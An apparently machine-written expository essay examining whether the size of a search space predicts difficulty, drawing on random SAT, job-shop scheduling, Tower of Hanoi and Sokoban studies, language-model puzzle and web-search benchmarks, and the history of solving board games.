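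One of their experiments tests the count particularly well. They removed conditions from random formulas, choosing only those whose removal left the backbone unchanged. Removing a condition cannot destroy a solution, since any setting that satisfied all the conditions still satisfies the rest, so K stayed the same or increased. N stayed the same, but the formulas became considerably harder for WalkSAT.

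### Clusters and frozen variables

Since then, physicists and mathematicians have studied how solutions are arranged in much larger formulas. According to calculations that are widely trusted but not fully proved, the solutions of random 3-SAT split into many separate clusters at about 3.86 conditions per variable, and the last solutions disappear at about 4.27.

Good local search methods still find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas after clusters form, in time roughly proportional to the number of variables, up to about 4.2 clauses per variable. In XORSAT, local methods get stuck as soon as the clusters form. The difference seems to be that every XORSAT cluster contains frozen variables, which keep the same value throughout the cluster. They are like a backbone for that cluster rather than for the whole formula. Random 3-SAT still has clusters without frozen variables well beyond 3.86 clauses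 per variable, and solvers tend to find their solutions there.

The limit also depends on how much time a solver has. In 2025, Maria Chiara Angelini and colleagues found that, on random SAT formulas, there is no single ratio of conditions to variables at which simulated annealing stops working. Simulated annealing is a local search that accepts worse settings less and less often as it runs. It can solve formulas with more conditions per variable if its running time may grow with the square of the number of variables instead of in proportion to it.

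Most of the rigorous results about arrangement concern formulas with many variables in each condition, so they don't settle what happens with three.

### Counting what the solver visits

In job-shop scheduling, a factory has to pass each job through a set of machines in a given order. Each machine handles one job at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. For ten jobs and ten machines, there are (10!)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁶⁵, ways to order the jobs on the machines, but many are impossible because jobs would have to wait for one another in a circle.

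In *Linking Search Space Structure, Run-Time Dynamics, and Problem Difficulty* (2005), Watson, Whitley and Howe studied tabu search, one of the best methods for this problem. At each step it swaps two neighbouring jobs on a machine, choosing the best swap available even if that makes the schedule worse. It then forbids reversing that swap for the next several steps, so that it doesn't return straight to a dead end it has just left.

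In earlier work, they had tested the obvious predictors on random problems with six jobs and either four or six machines, using 1,000 problems of each size. The number of optimal schedules, the size of the backbone and the average distance between local optima each accounted for between 22 and 54 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of search effort.

The number of optimal schedules still predicts running time to some extent. Among 100 problems with ten jobs and ten machines, those with more than 100,000 optimal schedules took a median of about 13,000 steps, compared with about 66,000 for the rest. But the hardest problem had about 1.5 million optimal schedules.

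Watson and colleagues predicted search effort better with measures of how far the solver has to move to reach a solution. The table gives the share of the variation in search effort that each measure explained.

| Measure | 6 jobs, 4 machines | 6 jobs, 6 machines | 10 jobs, 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from random dead ends to the nearest optimal schedule | 83% | 65% | 46% |
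| Average distance from the schedules the solver visits to the nearest optimal one | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Simulated walk towards and away from the nearest optimal schedule | 96% | 96% | 97% |

The second measure works better than the first because tabu search never goes near many of the dead ends. On the larger problems, the schedules it visited were on average 37 per cent closer to an optimal schedule than random dead ends were.

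For the third, Watson and colleagues described each schedule only by its distance from the nearest optimal one and whether the last step had moved closer or further away. They ran tabu search on each problem and recorded how often it moved closer or further away at each distance. They then simulated a walk with those probabilities and counted the steps until it reached distance zero. For all but 32 of the 2,000 small problems, the predicted average number of steps was within a factor of two of the actual average.

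They concluded that tabu search behaves much like a random walk within a limited region, which consists mainly of dead ends and schedules one or two swaps away from them. The running time depends on what they call the effective size of this region, which takes into account how large the region is, how many optimal schedules it contains and where they lie. They used the greatest distance from an optimal schedule that the solver regularly reached as a rough measure of the region's width.

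This accounts for a difference that the full count misses. In some factories every job visits the machines in the same order. With six jobs and six machines, such problems took tabu search an average of about 12,000 steps, against 280 when each job had its own random order. The number of ways to order the jobs on the machines is the same in both cases, but the region was much wider when the jobs shared an order, with a maximum distance of about 69 instead of 27. (Counting only the possible schedules would also get the ranking right, since none of the orderings are impossible when every job takes the same route.)

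The region depends on the solver as much as on the problem. When Watson and colleagues made tabu search forbid reversals for longer, the maximum distance grew by about 6 per cent and the average number of steps nearly doubled. Using a more selective rule for choosing swaps on the same problems often changed the number of steps by a factor of ten, and in the worst case by nearly a hundred, so no number calculated from the problem alone could have predicted the step counts under both rules.

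Holger Hoos found that the number of steps a local search program for SAT needs varies from run to run in nearly the same way as the number of tries in blind guessing, at least on hard problems. The program can therefore behave as if it were guessing at random in a much smaller "virtual" search space. For a formula with 90 backbone variables and 100 solutions, Singer and colleagues' fitted line gives a median of about 4,600 flips. The target is 93 bits in the full space, but a random guesser with the same median would be looking for a target of about 13 bits.

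So a count can predict search time very well if it covers what the solver actually explores, but it is hard to get that count before the search. Watson and colleagues needed every optimal schedule of each problem, as well as records of tabu search finding some of them. They could apply the simulated walk to only 42 of the 100 larger random problems because the others had too many optimal schedules.

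The model was still useful for predicting the effects of changes to the solver. It implied, for example, that starting tabu search from a better schedule would save almost no time on a hard problem unless that schedule was very close to an optimal one. Watson and colleagues tested eight other ways of choosing the starting schedule on the 42 problems, and none changed the average amount of search needed by as much as 3 per cent.

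## Puzzles given to people and to language models

A psychologist can change the story around a puzzle without changing its search space. If the size of that space determined difficulty, people would take about the same time to solve every version.

### Monsters and disks

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible positions, because each disk can be on any peg and the size rule fixes the order of disks that share one. Only one of these positions is the goal, so the puzzle's difficulty by this measure is log₂ 27 ≈ 4.8 bits.

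In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) gave people disguised versions of this puzzle. In one, three monsters of different sizes pass three globes to one another under strict rules of etiquette. In another, the monsters keep their globes but make them grow or shrink. Every version has the same 27 positions and the same legal moves between them, but the hardest took people about 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary one with disks and pegs. Versions in which the monsters changed the size of something took about twice as long as those in which they passed things around. A blind search would take 16 times as long only if the puzzle had 432 positions instead of 27.

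The difficulty came from applying the rules. A player with real disks can see which one is on top. In one of the size-changing versions, a monster may not change its globe to the same size as a larger monster's. To check a move, the player has to imagine the new size, look for other globes of that size and compare the monsters holding them. Kotovsky and colleagues found that this load on memory left people unable to plan, so people wandered among the positions until practice made the rules easy to apply. Once they could plan a couple of moves ahead, they went quickly to the goal.

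Later experimenters found a much smaller gap than 16 to 1 when people moved the pieces on a computer screen while thinking aloud, instead of working with pencil and paper. But any gap between these versions is evidence against the claim that equal counts mean equal difficulty. The experiment does not test the weaker claim, because the count never varied.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. Levels differ greatly in how many positions they allow. The computer scientists Petr Jarušek and Radek Pelánek used records of people playing them to investigate what makes a level hard.

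The number of positions was not a useful predictor of human difficulty. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.11, which was not statistically significant. *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban* (2019) gives further results from the same work. Some of the figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations and others are Spearman, which compare only rank orders, so small differences between them mean little.

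| Measure of the level | Correlation with human difficulty | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positions | −0.11 | Pearson |
| Length of the shortest solution | 0.30 | Pearson |
| Length of the shortest solution | 0.47 | Spearman |
| Number of counterintuitive moves | 0.69 | Spearman |
| Simulated wandering through the positions | 0.76 | Pearson |
| How far the level splits into independent parts | 0.82 | Spearman |

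A counterintuitive move pushes a box away from a marked square so that the player can bring it back later. A player who tries to get closer to the goal with every push will go wrong on a level that needs many of these moves, much as a hill-climber goes wrong by following a slope that doesn't lead to the summit.

The best predictor of difficulty was whether the player could deal with some of the boxes separately. Suppose a level consists of two closed rooms with 1,000 positions each. The level has a million positions in total, but a player who solves the rooms one at a time has only 2,000 to explore. Simon's safe with the clicking dials was easy for the same reason.

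The simulated wanderer resembles the random walk that Watson and colleagues used to predict how much work tabu search needs in job-shop scheduling. Both require the problem to be solved first. *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban* points out that solution length, counterintuitive moves and decomposition are hard to compute in general for the same reason.

The correlation of −0.11 describes differences among Sokoban levels that people played, so it does not show that a level with fifty boxes would be no harder than one with two. But it does directly test the weaker claim that levels with larger spaces are at least slightly harder on average, and in this set they were not.

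### Logic grids

For language models, the best evidence for the number of candidates as a measure of difficulty comes from *ZebraLogic*. Its puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in attributes such as name, favourite drink and hobby, and the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. The test has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes (4 candidates) to six houses with six attributes (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷). Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so identifying it in the largest puzzles takes about 57 bits of information.

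The table shows the percentage of puzzles that five models solved completely, grouped by the number of candidates.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

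These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Every model's accuracy falls from each column to the next, as the weaker claim predicts, but the size of the fall varies a great deal. Between the first column and the last, the number of candidates grows at least ten-million-fold, which would cut a guesser's chance of success by the same factor. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, one of two reasoning models in the table, falls by a factor of only three and a half. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.

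*ZebraLogic* also grades each puzzle by the number of contradictions, or "conflicts", that Z3 meets while solving it. Z3 is a standard program that solves logical conditions by backtracking. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only simple deduction from one clue to the next, while one with many needs trial and error. Accuracy also falls as conflicts increase, and most of the models struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million candidates or caused more than 20 conflicts.

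The number of conflicts seems to match a reasoning model's work more closely than the number of candidates does. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per conflict. A puzzle with nearly 20 conflicts therefore took about 8,000 tokens, far too few to examine ten million candidates. Above 30 conflicts, the amount of reasoning levelled off.

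Larger grids usually cause more conflicts, and *ZebraLogic* does not separate the effects of grid size and conflicts by holding either fixed. Its puzzles would allow a rough test. Four houses with three attributes give 13,824 candidate solutions and five houses with two attributes give 14,400, so any large difference in accuracy between these grids would have to come from something other than the size of the solution space.

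Size alone can't determine how hard a puzzle is. One type of clue in the test places a value directly, as in "the tea drinker lives in House 3". Thirty-six such clues would give the whole answer to a six-by-six puzzle, so a solver would only have to copy them, even though the puzzle would still have 1.4 × 10¹⁷ candidates and one solution. *ZebraLogic* avoids puzzles like this by deleting clues that the solution doesn't need, which probably makes size a better guide to difficulty within the test than outside it.

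In the same test, GPT-4o solved 2.5 per cent of the puzzles in the third column in one attempt and 49 per cent in at least one of 128 attempts. A uniform guesser with 128 tries among a million candidates would succeed on about one puzzle in 8,000. The model's attempts were also guesses in a sense, but they came from a base distribution that already favoured grids consistent with many of the clues.

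### Menus and formulas

ZebraLogic fixes K at one. Testing whether the target fraction affects a language model's performance requires varying K as well, which SAT formulas allow. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) generated about 5,000 formulas. Most of the tests were random 3-SAT with up to ten variables. They turned each formula into a menu problem. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie, so he is happy if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model has to choose an order that pleases everyone or report that none exists.

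Four ordinary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did fairly well on formulas with few or many conditions, but their accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent on those in between, where conventional solvers slow down. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also dropped there, but it stayed higher than the other models' accuracy on easy formulas.

Hazra and colleagues then plotted accuracy on the solvable formulas against K/N, which they call the satisfiability ratio. The ordinary models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, in both the easy and the hard regions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed with the ratio.

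Clark and colleagues had found a similar contrast between local search, whose performance depended on the number of solutions, and a backtracking solver, whose performance hardly did. DeepSeek-R1's working often looked like backtracking, while the other models did not backtrack consistently. A solver that proposes a plausible order with little checking succeeds more often when more orders are acceptable, so a strong dependence on K/N may partly reflect guessing.

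Ten variables have only 1,024 possible settings, so a person could check even the "hard" formulas by hand in a long afternoon. The experiment is good evidence about how these models approached the task, but it can't show how the effort required would grow for formulas with hundreds of variables.

### Long solutions and hard choices

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple set off a public argument about what makes a puzzle hard for a language model. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two groups of checkers along a line, rearranging stacks of blocks, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

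Shojaee and colleagues made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model. Close to that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve planning problems.

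Size therefore predicted failure within each puzzle, but predicted it poorly across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. If search spaces are measured by the number of possible move sequences, the two puzzles have similar upper limits. A Hanoi player has at most three legal moves at each turn, which gives up to 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, sequences of 31 moves. With six people, a two-seat boat has at most 21 possible loads per crossing, which gives up to 21¹¹, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, sequences of 11 crossings.

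Within days, Opus and Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Apple group had measured difficulty by the number of moves, which confuses carrying out a solution with finding it. (The first author is Claude Opus, a language model.) The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks, but in their account each move is trivial to choose and requires no search. River crossing takes few moves, but the solver has to search among several options at every step. They wrote that this explains how a model can make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail within five in river crossing.

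The claim that the Tower of Hanoi requires no search is right for a solver that knows the rule. On every other turn, the solver moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The people who struggled with the monsters-and-globes version did not know this rule and had to search a lot, so whether a puzzle requires search depends on the solver as well as the puzzle.

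An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple supports the reply on this point. When they put a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models didn't have to discover one, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The group counted this as further evidence of weak reasoning. It may be, but it also means that difficulty finding the solution wasn't what stopped the models.

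Occasional mistakes could produce the same collapse. A solver that has the correct method but makes a mistake once in every hundred moves would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73 per cent of the time, and the 255 moves for eight disks 8 per cent of the time. For ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, its chance would be about 1 in 30,000. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors to explain which puzzles a sequence model can learn. Its explanation depends on how local the effects of each move are, how many moves are available and how fast the solution lengthens as the puzzle grows, but not on the number of positions.

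Opus and Lawsen preferred another explanation, that the models reached their output limits. Their arithmetic doesn't support this. They assumed that a model has to reprint the whole list of moves at every step, which makes the output grow with the square of the number of moves. If it prints the list once, at their estimate of five tokens per move, eight disks take about 1,300 tokens. The models' limits were 64,000 tokens or more, which is enough for 13 disks. Opus and Lawsen also asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. A few lines of code can produce all 32,767 moves, just as one line of Python produced Ord's ten million alternating digits.

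"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" points out that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat seats three. This was its most damaging criticism of Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking", which had scored models as failing on those puzzles.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. To avoid long outputs, they asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from where the last had finished. The model still broke down at about eight disks, so limited output length did not fully explain the failure. They also had two copies of the model take turns on the puzzle. The pair began to struggle at four disks. It rarely made an illegal move, but often went back and forth among the same positions without finishing.

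The river crossings contradicted both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. So more people did not mean more difficulty, as the Apple group's scale assumed, and river crossing did not always require much search, as the reply had claimed. (A later version of the reply leaves river crossing out of its comparison.)

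The four-seat puzzle has an easy routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule, and 197 crossings are enough for 100 pairs. A three-seat boat can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split some of them up and keep checking who is left with whom.

The rule allows an arrangement only if all the agents are on the same bank or every actor is with their own agent. This gives 3 × 2ⁿ − 2 arrangements for n pairs, and the boat can be on either bank.

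| Puzzle | Positions | Bits | Moves in a solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing, 5 pairs, 3 seats | 188 | 7.6 | 11 | The hardest crossing it faced |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 6,561 | 12.7 | 255 | Began to fail |
| River crossing, 100 pairs, 4 seats | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 103 | 197 | Solved it reliably |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the difficult crossings have a "drastically reduced solution space". They may be right that few routes lead to the far bank when the boat is barely large enough, but they did not count the routes. The model handled a target of 103 bits, measured by counting positions rather than routes, but had trouble with one of 7.6 bits.

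Familiarity may matter as well. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that written solutions to large river crossings are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. They add that computational complexity isn't enough to tell which of two puzzles is easier for a language model without knowing its training data, and that they meant their size scale for comparisons within one puzzle. This sensible restriction applies to most of the counts in this field.

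### Searching the web for a hash

The clearest recent defence of counting concerns web search. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen et al., June 2026) argues that the difficulty of a search task depends on how many candidates the searcher has to collect, and rejects the common view that it depends on the number of steps. Naming the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel prize takes at least four steps, but each step has a single answer. The question "which papers at this conference have a first author who studied at MIT?" takes fewer steps, but the searcher has to list all the papers before checking their authors.

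For puzzles, Opus and Lawsen drew the same distinction between length and search. Wu and colleagues also claim that the number of candidates then sets the difficulty.

A large solution space often doesn't make a task hard, because the searcher may not need to check each candidate. Suppose the task is to find a ballad that the singer Jay Chou released in 2003, over four minutes long, with a piano. In principle, the searcher has to list his songs and check each one, but a search engine has already indexed them, so the searcher can type in the whole description instead. The paper describes this as turning a search through N candidates into a single lookup.

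That concession greatly limits the thesis. Search engines rely on the connection between the words of a question and the words on the pages that answer it. Ordinary questions have this structure, so the number of candidates determines how much work a search takes only after someone has removed the structure. Wu and colleagues remove it deliberately in a test called VERITAS. A typical task names a source, such as all the models that Google has published on the website Hugging Face, and gives the MD5 hash of one of them. MD5 is a fingerprinting function like SHA-256, and its 32-character codes have no visible relation to the original text. The searcher can check a candidate's code instantly, but a search engine can't use the code to find the candidate.

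Some tasks ask for several targets at once. If a searcher goes through N candidates in random order and has to find all k of the targets, the average number of tries is

k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

This is about half the list for one target and four fifths of the list for four targets. Extra targets make this task harder, but they made the switch panel easier because the person at the panel could stop at the first one. If the searcher can check only T of the N candidates, the chance of finding all k targets is roughly (T/N)ᵏ.

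The formulas are correct, but the test results don't follow them. Gemini 3 Pro found a single target in 43.0 per cent of its attempts. If the formula held, its success rate would be about 18 per cent for two targets and about one in 700,000 for sixteen. The measured rates were 32.6 and 22.1 per cent. When the researchers asked for the entire list, it also succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time. The natural interpretation, which Wu and colleagues partly accept, is that the model found a complete or nearly complete list in about a fifth of its attempts, and in those attempts the number of targets made no difference.

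In one of their examples, the task was to find the Google model on Hugging Face with a given hash. The hash prevented the agent (a language model with access to a search engine, a web browser and Python) from looking up the answer, so it looked up the candidates instead. It ran one search, opened a Hugging Face address that automatically lists an author's models, and hashed the whole list with one short program. A list ten times as long would have needed hardly any more steps.

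In their other example, the agent was looking for four Google software projects and failed. It tested only six projects, which it had found through a search engine. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to an incomplete list, but a complete one would not have helped, because the four hashes in the agent's program, as printed, differ from the four in the question.

The main results give the thesis mixed support. VERITAS has four levels, and Wu and colleagues tested nine models on the top three.

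| Model | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4 | 17.9 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

The figures are the percentages of tasks each model solved at least once in four attempts. All nine models did worst on the extra-hard tasks. But four of them, including three of the five in the table, did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, although Wu and colleagues write that success falls consistently from each level to the next for every model.

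The levels differ in more than the number of candidates. A medium task combines seven sources. A hard task uses one source but asks about a detail, such as the first line of a song, that the agent has to look up separately for each candidate. An extra-hard task combines seven jobs of this kind. The low scores on extra-hard tasks could therefore reflect the number of separate jobs as much as the number of candidates. These tasks have roughly 700 candidates or more, but GPT-5, the most successful model, averaged only 37 searches and page visits per attempt, so it can't have been looking up the candidates one at a time.

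Wu and colleagues also predict that going from one source to seven will divide the success rate by seven. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 43.0 per cent with one source and one target to an average of 18.8 per cent per attempt on the medium tasks, a factor of about 2.3. Wu and colleagues report that the pattern for different numbers of targets held for candidate lists of different sizes, but they don't give success rates for tasks that differ only in list size, which they would need to support their thesis.

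## The record of games: forecasts made from the number of positions

Board games are a natural test of the number of positions as a measure of difficulty, because people estimated the sizes of many games and published forecasts about them before computers had mastered the games. We can now compare those sizes and forecasts with what happened.

### Positions and lines of play

Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, defined two measures of a game's size. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. Game-tree complexity is the number of lines of play that a program would have to follow, trying every move for both sides, to find out who wins. People usually estimate game-tree complexity by raising the average number of legal moves per turn to the power of the average number of turns. Chess has about 35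 legal moves per turn and about 80 turns per game, which gives roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, lines of play. Even tic-tac-toe has far more lines of play (about 9! = 362,880) than positions (5,478), because players can reach the same position by playing the same moves in different orders.

Neither number is quite N, because a solver is looking for a strategy, which gives a move for every position that might arise, and a game has far more strategies than positions. But a program that works out the result of every position has to do work roughly proportional to the number of positions, so that number is a sensible starting point.

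Solving a game means working out what happens when neither side makes a mistake. Allis distinguished three levels. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result from the starting position, a weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it, and a strong solution covers every legal position. In the table below, "solved" means at least weakly solved. Beating the best humans is a lower standard, since a program only has to make fewer serious mistakes than they do. Go programs have been stronger than any human since about 2016, yet in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the best programs in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

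| Game | Positions | Lines of play | Solved | Beat the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | 1988 | 1988 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10³¹ | 2007 | 1994 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | 2023 | 1997 |
| Chess | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ | No | 1997 |
| Gomoku | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 1992 | 1992, moving first |
| Stratego | 10¹¹⁵ | 10⁵³⁵ | No | 2025 |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 10³⁶⁰ | No | 2016 |
| Poker (two-player no-limit hold'em) | – | 10¹⁶⁴ | No | 2017 |

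Most of the sizes are rough figures from a list in *Games solved*, a university lecture (Hsu, 2013). For example, Allis put checkers at 10¹⁸ positions, and a later count gave 5 × 10²⁰. The dates for beating humans are mostly those of famous matches, which can be later than when programs overtook humans. The Othello program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997, but Allis had already written in 1994 that the best programs were stronger than any human.

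The figures of 10⁵³⁵ for Stratego and 10¹⁶⁴ for poker count points in the tree of possible games, so they belong in the column for lines of play, although Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) calls them numbers of "states". The article also says that researchers found a winning strategy for the 10¹⁶⁴-state version of poker in 2015, but their result was for limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and only about 10¹⁷ states.

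### Why gomoku was easier than chess

In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. The game has around 10⁵⁹ times as many positions as chess, which nobody is close to solving. Allis solved gomoku in August 1992 on eleven workstations, proving that Black, who moves first, can always win.

The explanation starts with threats. If Black has four stones in a row with a free square at one end, White must take that square or lose. Three in a row with enough room on both sides is also a threat, because Black can extend it to four with both ends open, and White can't block both ends. White has only a few useful replies to such a three. Black can often string threats together until one move makes two at once, and White can answer only one of them.

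Suppose Black can win in five moves. With about 200 legal moves at each turn, a program that tried every move would have to search 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, lines of play. If every Black move is a threat with one possible answer, and Black has ten threats to choose from at each move, there are only 10⁵ lines to search.

Allis simplified the search further by letting White make all the useful replies to a threat at once. If Black's attack works even against the extra stones, it works whichever reply White chooses. The program could therefore search for an attack as if Black were playing alone, then check whether White had counter-threats that would stop it.

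The quiet moves before a winning attack needed an ordinary search of both sides' options, but threats removed most of this search too. Allis's solution contains 6,824 positions after Black's third stone. White can reply on any of 220 empty squares in each, giving about 1.5 million replies in total, but only 20,859 positions remain at the next step. Black could answer nearly all the other replies with a winning attack. The whole solution has 138,790 positions.

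The figure of 10¹⁰⁵ also exaggerates the size of the game that people play. It allows each of the 225 squares to be black, white or empty, so most of the positions it counts have around 150 stones. Allis assumed that a typical game lasts about 30 moves. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ ways to place 15 black and 15 white stones, which is close to the number of chess positions. This removes most of the difference in size between the two games, but it doesn't explain why this game is solved and chess isn't.

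Chess can also end suddenly, by checkmate, but Allis noted that players usually try to win material first. Most attacking moves in chess leave the defender with several good replies, and White's advantage from moving first is small. In Gomoku, the first player's advantage is large enough for a program to find a forced win.

Tournament players reduce that advantage by playing renju, a variant that forbids Black certain moves. Professional renju also restricts the opening. All these games have about 10¹⁰⁵ positions. Allis expected renju without the opening rules to take at most ten times as much effort to solve as gomoku, and other researchers solved it in 2000. Allis thought the professional form would be unsolvable for the foreseeable future, because its opening rules leave neither side with a clear advantage. If he was right, restricting the first few moves makes the game much harder to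 solve but hardly changes the number of positions.

### Hex and Nim

For some games, a short argument proves who wins on a board of any size. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. A game can't end in a draw, because a player can only block the other's connection by completing their own.

In 1949 John Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for the cell they had already taken, they could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The same argument works on a 3 × 3 board and a 1,000 × 1,000 board.

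The proof that the first player wins Hex is an ultra-weak solution, so it doesn't give the winning moves. Programs have found explicit winning strategies only for boards up to about 10 × 10, and computer scientists have proved that finding the winner from an arbitrary Hex position is hard in the worst case. The number of positions is therefore irrelevant to determining who wins from the empty board, but it may still matter a great deal for playing well.

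Nim has a short argument that also supplies the moves. Players take turns removing as many objects as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find a winning move, write the size of each heap in binary and add the columns without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, as in the XORSAT equations. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

011 + 100 + 101 = 010

The total isn't zero, so the player to move can win by making it zero. They do this by reducing the heap of 3 to 1, which gives 001 + 100 + 101 = 000. Any move by the opponent changes one heap, which makes the total nonzero again, and the first player can always return it to zero. The position with no objects left has a total of zero, so the first player is the one who reaches it.

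A game of Nim with 100 heaps of a billion objects has about 10⁹⁰⁰ positions, far more than Go, yet a computer can find a winning move in well under a millisecond. Hex and Nim, like Ord's files, show that a question can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. Both games are exceptions that mathematicians noticed for their elegance, so they are weak evidence about a typical game.

### Forecasts about chess and Go

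In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. He observed that the best chess programs still played like good club amateurs after some 25 years of work. He thought programs avoided the explosion mainly by using human knowledge of the particular problem. His report contributed to deep cuts in British funding for AI research.

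Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess 24 years later. The win partly supports Lighthill's view, because Deep Blue's programmers worked with grandmasters on its formula for judging positions. But Deep Blue also searched about 200 million positions a second, and that search was useful despite the combinatorial explosion. AlphaZero is harder to reconcile with his view. In 2017 it learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and beat one of the strongest existing programs.

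Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, less than 19 years later. Hut based his forecast only partly on the number of positions. He also reasonably pointed out that an intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months' practice.

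A forecast based on size alone would have been much worse. Go has 10²³⁷ times as many lines of play as chess. If the computing power a program needed were proportional to the number of lines of play, and computing power doubled every two years, programs would have beaten the best Go players about 1,570 years after they beat the best chess players. AlphaGo avoided most of the search by using neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions. It examined thousands of times fewer positions per move than Deep Blue had.

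### Forecasts about solving games

In 1990 Allis and two colleagues predicted how well programs would play 15 games by the year 2000. They expected five to be solved: Connect Four, Qubic (four in a row on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube), nine men's morris, gomoku and awari. The first two had already been solved, although the forecasters didn't know that Qubic had been. Gomoku was solved in 1992, nine men's morris in 1993, and awari in 2002, two years after the deadline. The forecasters also expected chess programs to match the world champion and Go programs to remain amateurs, and were right about both. They were too optimistic about bridge, as Allis acknowledged.

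This is a good record, but the forecasters knew much more about the games than their sizes. Someone who ranked the games by number of positions would not have put gomoku and awari on the same list. Allis's thesis considers whether a game can end suddenly, whether pieces leave the board during play, and how good the existing programs are.

Size was most useful to him when he could store a result for every position. In 1994 he put the limit of this method at about 10¹¹ positions. Nine men's morris has about 10¹⁰ and had already been solved largely in this way. He calculated that awari, with about 10¹², would need two terabytes of disk space, and expected people to solve it once they had the hardware. Researchers later solved it using a database of 889 billion positions.

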